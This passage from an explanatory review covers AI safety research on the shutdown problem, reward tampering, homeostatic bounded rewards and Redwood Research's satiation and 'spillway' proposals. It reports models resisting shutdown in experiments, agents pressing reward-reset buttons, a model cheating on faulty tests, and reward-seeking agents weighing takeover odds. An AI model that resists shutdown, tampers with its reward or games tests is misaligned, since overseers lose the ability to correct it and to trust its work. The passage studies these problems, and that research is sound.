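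Martin and colleagues suggest using negative rewards as a tripwire that needs no explicit rule about when to stop. They warn that a death-seeking agent would be dangerous and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design problem.

### Being indifferent to shutdown

Many researchers would prefer an agent that neither resists shutdown nor seeks it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats both an agent that causes its own shutdown and one that blocks it as failures. Soares and colleagues considered an agent that values work if nobody presses its button and shutdown if somebody does. Suppose the work is worth 10 and there is a 50% chance of a press. By giving up 1 unit of work, the agent can lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 90%. It will lower the chance if shutdown is worth less than 7.75, and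 raise it if shutdown is worth more than 10.25. If shutdown is worth 10, the agent has no reason to do either.

Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference, which aims to make an agent expect the same utility whether or not someone presses its shutdown button, by adding a compensating amount when the button is pressed. According to Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an agent under the original version lost nothing by deleting its own shutdown code, because the worse it expected to do at shutting down, the more compensation it expected.

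Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied a similar problem in learning agents. A robot receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so the average reward for an outdoor trip falls to 0.5 and the robot may learn to stay inside. Preventing this requires the agent to learn as if nobody will interrupt it again. Q-learning already does this, and SARSA needs only a small change. One objection, raised on Arbital, is that these methods work because the agents cannot foresee interruption, whereas a more capable AI probably could.

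An agent indifferent to shutdown is less likely than a shutdown-seeking one to threaten people, but it provides no tripwire. If it becomes too capable, it keeps running until someone notices and presses the shutdown button.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that indifference between longer and shorter runs can also make an agent less useful. In a simple grid, an agent trained to be indifferent collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. It chooses at random whether to press the button, however many coins the extra time would bring. If a short run yields 1 coin and a long one yields 100, the agent averages about 50.

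Thorstad doubts that researchers have shown the problem to be hard enough to justify such drawbacks. He discusses an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs to finish mathematics problems. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in all three models tested. None of these tests involved a task where staying on would do serious harm, so they are weak evidence about the cases a tripwire is meant for. Thorstad thinks it could be desirable for an agent to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

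## Rewards that can be fully satisfied

Some researchers hope to make tampering pointless by capping reward at a level an agent can reach with little effort. An agent already receiving the maximum would gain nothing by seizing its reward signal or harming anyone. But an agent is rarely certain that it will keep receiving the maximum, and one that learns by trial and error may not find the behaviour that is optimal under the cap.

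### Rewards of zero or one

Threatening an agent with a large penalty for capturing its reward signal is a weak deterrent if the agent could then write any number it liked into the signal. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a reward of one million has an expected value of 1,000.

One forum proposal is to build an agent that cares only about rewards of exactly 0 or 1. Designers can't do this just by handing out zeros and ones, because an agent that captured the signal could still write in a larger number. The agent's own decision rule has to replace each reward $R$ with

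$$R' = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } R \in \{0,1\} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A captured signal that reads one million is then worth nothing. In a task with a single reward, the agent gains from a takeover only if

$$P(R=1 \mid \text{takeover}) > P(R=1 \mid \text{no takeover})$$

An agent that is 98% sure of being rewarded for honest work should therefore reject a takeover that has a 60% chance of success. Such an agent is an improvement over one that would gamble on any chance of an enormous reward, but the proposer did not know how to build its decision rule.

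The agent may still gather resources to guard its reward. If guarding would raise its chance of keeping the full reward from 98% to 99%, its expected reward would rise by 0.01, and it has no other goal that would count against guarding. As in the switch-off calculation, a maximiser acts on a small gain if it loses nothing by acting.

People could reduce the gain from a takeover by making honest work almost certain to earn reward, which means rarely withholding reward by mistake. The proposer suggests rolling a die whenever people suspect a takeover, and withholding the reward only on a six. If false accusations would otherwise deprive an honest agent of its reward 5% of the time, the die reduces this to less than 1%. But it also lets the agent keep its reward after five out of six detected takeovers. The proposer doubts that the scheme would restrain a superintelligent agent, because such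 an agent might complete a takeover in milliseconds.

### A reward with a proven ceiling

Designers can also build the limit on reward into the reward function. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, an agent has needs that grow over time, as hunger does, and it earns reward by reducing them. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether this kind of reward resists tampering.

Metoyer's agents had three needs: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each need is a number between 0 and 1 that starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. A new view lowers the first need by 0.1, while picking up an object or changing the state of a door lowers the matching need by up to 1. The agent's total drive $D$ is the sum of the squares of its needs, and its reward at each step is the fall in drive:

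$$r_t = D_t - D_{t+1}$$

The drive starts at $3 \times 0.5^2 = 0.75$. When the rewards for an episode of $T$ steps are added up, the intermediate drives cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t = D_0 - D_T \le 0.75$$

An agent's total reward therefore can't exceed the need it started with. If its needs grow again, it receives negative rewards for the growth before it can receive positive rewards for relieving them. Metoyer proves that this limit also holds with discounting, whatever the agent does.

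Agents received this reward on top of an ordinary reward for finishing a task. In DoorKey, an agent has 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In KeyCorridor, it has 270 steps to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball. The task reward is between 0.1 and 1, and is higher the sooner the agent finishes.

Metoyer then turned an action that normally does nothing into a button that resets all three needs to zero. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, pressing it tampers with the reward function's input. The first press can give the agent the full 0.75, but after that the button gains it almost nothing. If each need grows by 1/160 per step, the agent receives about 0.012 in negative rewards over ten steps without relief, and the next press only gives back the same amount.

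The agents learned with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, for two million steps per run. A run counted as solved if the agent succeeded at least 90% of the time near the end of training. Metoyer varied how fast the needs grew and whether PPO rescaled its learning signal within each batch, a common adjustment called normalisation:

| Task | Growth per step | Normalisation | Solved with button | Solved without button |
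|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| DoorKey | 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| KeyCorridor | 1/160 | On | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Across the four DoorKey settings, agents solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with the button and 71 of 80 without it. The satisfaction reward helped until the button let agents supply it themselves. In the first setting, agents solved the task in 11 of 20 runs with only the task reward, in all 20 with the satisfaction reward added, and in 1 with the button added as well.

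### Satisfied agents that kept moving

The agents could earn more reward by solving the task after pressing the button, which counts against the obvious explanation that they gave up on the task because the button had fully satisfied the reward. An agent that fails the task can get at most 0.75 in total. Metoyer worked out the shortest solution to 200 layouts of each task and added one or two button presses. On every layout, the best of these plans returned at least 1.46. An ideal agent presses the button once at the start, and perhaps again just before the goal, and still solves the task.

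The trained agents got about 0.70 to 0.72 on the same DoorKey layouts, less than half of what was available. They chose actions almost at random rather than resting, and their episodes ran close to the time limit. They picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%. Depending on the setting, they pressed the button on 6% to 27% of steps, compared with 14% for an agent choosing among its seven actions at random.

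Metoyer suggests that the button made learning hard because random behaviour already kept the agent's needs low. An agent moving at random would press the button about 91 times in a full DoorKey episode. It could then earn much more reward only by reaching the goal, which it seldom did. The small, frequent relief from the button may also have made the rare task reward harder to learn from.

The training records fit this explanation, though no experiment tested it directly. In 79 of the 80 DoorKey runs with a button, the agent reached the goal at least once, usually early. In 77 runs it reached the goal and later failed. It had partly learned the task first in only seven of those 77, so most of the agents never acquired a skill they could later abandon.

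This button would not disable over-capable agents. A perfect planner would press it and carry on with its work, and the learner it did ruin was too weak to find the best policy.

### Charging for the button

A charge for each press brought the task back. These are the results for DoorKey with growth of 1/160 and normalisation on:

| Charge per press | Runs solved | Average success over training | Typical share of steps spent pressing |
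|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 4% | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 15% | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 60% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 82% | 0.0% |
| No button | 20 of 20 | 90% | None |

In a simplified version of the task, an ideal agent stops pressing once the charge exceeds about 0.011. Metoyer tried no charges between 0.01 and 0.1, so the point at which trained agents change their behaviour could be anywhere in that range. At a charge of 0.1, agents in seven of the 20 runs still pressed at least once per episode on average, but agents in all 20 solved the task.

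The charge worked partly because the agents couldn't cancel it. The button reset their needs, whereas the charge came out of a separate reward.

### Nine predictions that failed

Metoyer recorded predictions before each round of tests and grouped them into 23 hypotheses. The results did not support nine of these, including the hypothesis that, with the charge of 0.1, agents would keep pressing in 17 of 20 runs and solve the task in only three.

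Several others concerned "farming", in which an agent without a button repeatedly drops and picks up the key because each pick-up relieves a need. In DoorKey with normalisation on, farming rose from none of 20 runs at the slower growth rates to 18 of 20 at a growth rate of 1/30. The farming agents' total satisfaction reward was negative because their other two needs went unmet. Metoyer also expected farming in about 12 of 20 KeyCorridor runs at the fastest growth rate, but no run ended with an agent farming.

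A formula for predicting farming from the growth rate, the discount factor and the size of the reward also failed. It predicted that weighting future reward less would nearly eliminate farming, but agents still farmed in seven out of ten runs, as before. It also predicted that larger satisfaction rewards would increase farming when normalisation was off, but no agent farmed at any reward size. Metoyer also thought agents farmed because they had fallen into the habit before finding the goal. If so, starting them in the goal room early in training should have reduced farming, but they farmed in 10 of 20 runs, compared with 9 of 20 without the head start.

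A control that rewarded each event only once was expected to produce no farming, but the scoring rule labelled all ten of its runs as farming because it also counted agents that were merely prolonging the episode. Needs that refilled did not make agents learn faster, and normalisation did not increase repeated pressing, since every agent with a free button pressed it repeatedly. The ninth failed prediction was that at least a fifth of the agents that found the goal and then lost it would have partly learned the task before declining, but only 9% had.

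These failures make the main result more credible, because Metoyer clearly did not report only the guesses that were confirmed. They also show that no one can yet predict well what an agent will learn from a bounded reward. The study used two small tasks and one algorithm, and kept nearly all settings fixed. One of those settings controls how strongly PPO encourages random behaviour, so a different value might have let the agents escape.

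### Paying a model what it wants

If the agent is a language model, developers can also tell it that it already has its reward. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* recommends giving a model nearly everything it wants that developers can easily provide, as long as it isn't caught undermining them. For instance, if a model wants a high reward, developers could compute a training update using a reward of 1 without ever applying it to the model people use.

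The essay compares such wants to hunger. Hunger didn't evolve to make people good, but it is compatible with being good, and well-fed people have less reason to steal. The comparison is optimistic, because food satisfies hunger, whereas the woman with the dial on her brain stimulator kept seeking more. A second comparison is with a hungry dog, which obeys well if the trainer controls all the food and can see what the dog is doing. An agent doing research that people can't check is more like a hungry dog out of sight near a spilled bag of food, so an agent whose wants are better satisfied may do better work.

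To find the right payment, developers would offer the model a choice on a real task between a guaranteed payment and a gamble with a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most and a 1% chance of a neutral outcome. They would adjust the payment until the model was roughly indifferent, then provide it on every similar task. If the model wants nothing else, it should attempt a takeover only if it thinks its chance of success is above 99% times its confidence that developers will pay, which is the same comparison the binary agent makes. A model that is 90% confident of payment would need about an 89% chance of success.

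Wireheading traps use reward to make an agent stop. Here the payment is supposed to leave the agent working, with its desire for reward no longer affecting how it works. A simple model shows the difference. Suppose a model gives its score a weight of 0.9 and being helpful a weight of 0.1, and faces a programming task that it can pass only by cheating:

| | Value of cheating | Value of an honest failure |
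|---|---|---|
| Score depends on the tests | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Score is 1 whatever happens | 0.9 | 1.0 |

Once the score is guaranteed, it adds 0.9 to both options, so the model's small preference for helping determines which one it chooses. This works only if the model believes the guarantee. Cheating has the higher expected value unless the model is at least 89% sure that the tests don't count.

Redwood Research worries most that if the remaining tenth of the model's motivation is a desire for long-term power, satisfying the other nine-tenths would leave that desire to determine what the model does. The model would still be more afraid of getting caught than a pure power-seeker would, because it could lose its rewards. A model that cares only about its score would have no reason to do good work once the score is guaranteed. Developers could reserve a small bonus for good performance, but this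 would restore some of the incentive to cheat.

Satisfied models may also put in less effort. A model might keep working on a program after its tenth failed attempt only to get the reward. Some people who commented on drafts of the essay could not see why rewarding a model this way would make it less useful, while others thought it almost certainly would. Further training might restore the effort, but it might also teach the model not to be satisfied by rewards that are easy to provide.

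Redwood Research does not expect satiation to control a vastly superhuman system, which could be confident of winning no matter what developers offered. Satiation is therefore meant for models less capable than those a wireheading trap is supposed to work on. The group mainly hopes to use it to get honest safety research from models that can't yet take over but whose drive to score well makes their research sloppy.

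Finding out what a model wants is probably the biggest obstacle for now. A model may not trust the offer, or may fear that admitting to a desire for reward will count against it. The essay's trial consisted of two conversations in which Claude 4.6 Opus could choose between a $50 charitable donation and a 90% chance of something cheap that it wanted. It denied having hidden preferences both times. It reluctantly took the donation once and refused to choose the other time. The trial is very weak evidence of the model's motives, especially as one of the offers was badly designed.

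The procedure also needs a model whose preferences developers can satisfy one task at a time. Hacker-Opus, the model in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, appeared to fit, since it sought reward only within its current task. But according to *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, researchers have no clear way to tell whether a model wants reward for itself or as a means to something else. If the model wants reward only as a means, giving it reward would leave its underlying goal unsatisfied.

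Misbehaviour might also be a reflex with no goal behind it, in which case a guaranteed score would have no goal to satisfy. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that much current misbehaviour is like this, and that it continues even when the conversation removes the apparent motive.

### Giving reward hacking a single motive

The spillway proposal partly addresses that problem. Developers would give a model a desire for a high score before reinforcement learning, and teach it that acting on this desire is acceptable during training. If the model then thinks of the desire whenever it cheats on a flawed test, its cheating should come to depend on a desire that developers know how to satisfy.

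Redwood Research defines the score as whatever the developers' scoring function would assign to the work, not as a number stored somewhere. Similarly, a student can care about the grade an essay deserves, even if the teacher writes down the wrong one. A model motivated by this score would gain nothing by editing a record of it.

Developers would set the scoring function to return 1 for any answer and tell the model so. In the sample prompt, they also offer the model access to the function so that it can check. A model given a program it can't fix should then conclude that cheating would gain it nothing, make an honest attempt and report the failure. The sample prompt also includes the claim that earlier copies of the model behaved much better under this arrangement, which developers could honestly say only after testing it.

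Inoculation prompting has a similar purpose. Developers tell a model to exploit flaws during training, then remove the instruction when they deploy it, so that the model associates cheating with the instruction. Redwood Research worries that a model may learn to ignore an instruction that always recommends the same thing. It hopes that a motive established beforehand will last longer, but acknowledges that the two methods could interfere because each gives the model a different reason to cheat.

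Besides encouraging cheating and tying the model's skills to its score, a spillway might crowd out the good motives that are supposed to guide the model after deployment. A model that cared only about its score would behave well in safety training to earn a high score, and so might never learn to value good behaviour. It might also scheme better than a model with a collection of cheating reflexes, because a single goal is easier to plan around. Explaining the spillway to a model draws its attention to being in training, which could help it resist other attempts to change it.

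### First results

*Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* reports early results from the experiments that the group promised. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, on 93 programming problems, each with a faulty test that a correct program would fail. The model could see all the tests, so it could pass by writing the expected answers into its program.

Researchers first trained the model on invented documents about PRISM-4, an AI whose wish for a high score stops affecting it once the wish is satisfied. They then trained it on 200 "warm-start" examples in which PRISM-4, with its wish unsatisfied, reasons about its score and decides to cheat. During reinforcement learning, they told the model in the prompt that it was PRISM-4 and that its wish was unsatisfied. On ten new problems, they told it that the wish was satisfied.

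| Training method | Cheating on new problems |
|---|---|
| Spillway with warm-start | About 10% |
| Spillway without warm-start | About 100% |
| Best general inoculation prompt | About 50% |
| Inoculation prompt naming the exact trick | About 0% |

The spillway did better than general inoculation prompts in the comparison, but the inoculated models had no preparatory training. The documents alone did not help, and the warm-start examples used the same trick the model later needed. Developers who knew the trick in advance could usually detect and penalise it, or name it in an inoculation prompt, which worked better here.

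The warm-start may also have helped by leaving less cheating for the model to learn. Before reinforcement learning began, the model already cheated about 40% of the time when unsatisfied and almost never when satisfied. With less cheating to add, training may have spread less of it to the satisfied condition. A few of the 95 runs did not fit this pattern, so this is probably only part of the explanation.

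The model also did not acquire quite the motive the researchers wanted. When unsatisfied, it cheated even on simple problems with correct tests, where an honest program would have earned the same score. Because every training problem was faulty, training taught the model nothing useful, so the experiment could not test whether a satisfied model still works hard using skills it learned while seeking a score.

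Readers of the results questioned whether satisfaction had anything to do with the drop in cheating. The model might have learned to cheat under one prompt and failed to carry the habit over to another. They suggested repeating the experiment with two prompts that don't mention PRISM-4 or satisfaction, or with prompts that differ by only a few words. If cheating still fell to about 10% with the first pair, the change of prompt would be enough to explain the result.
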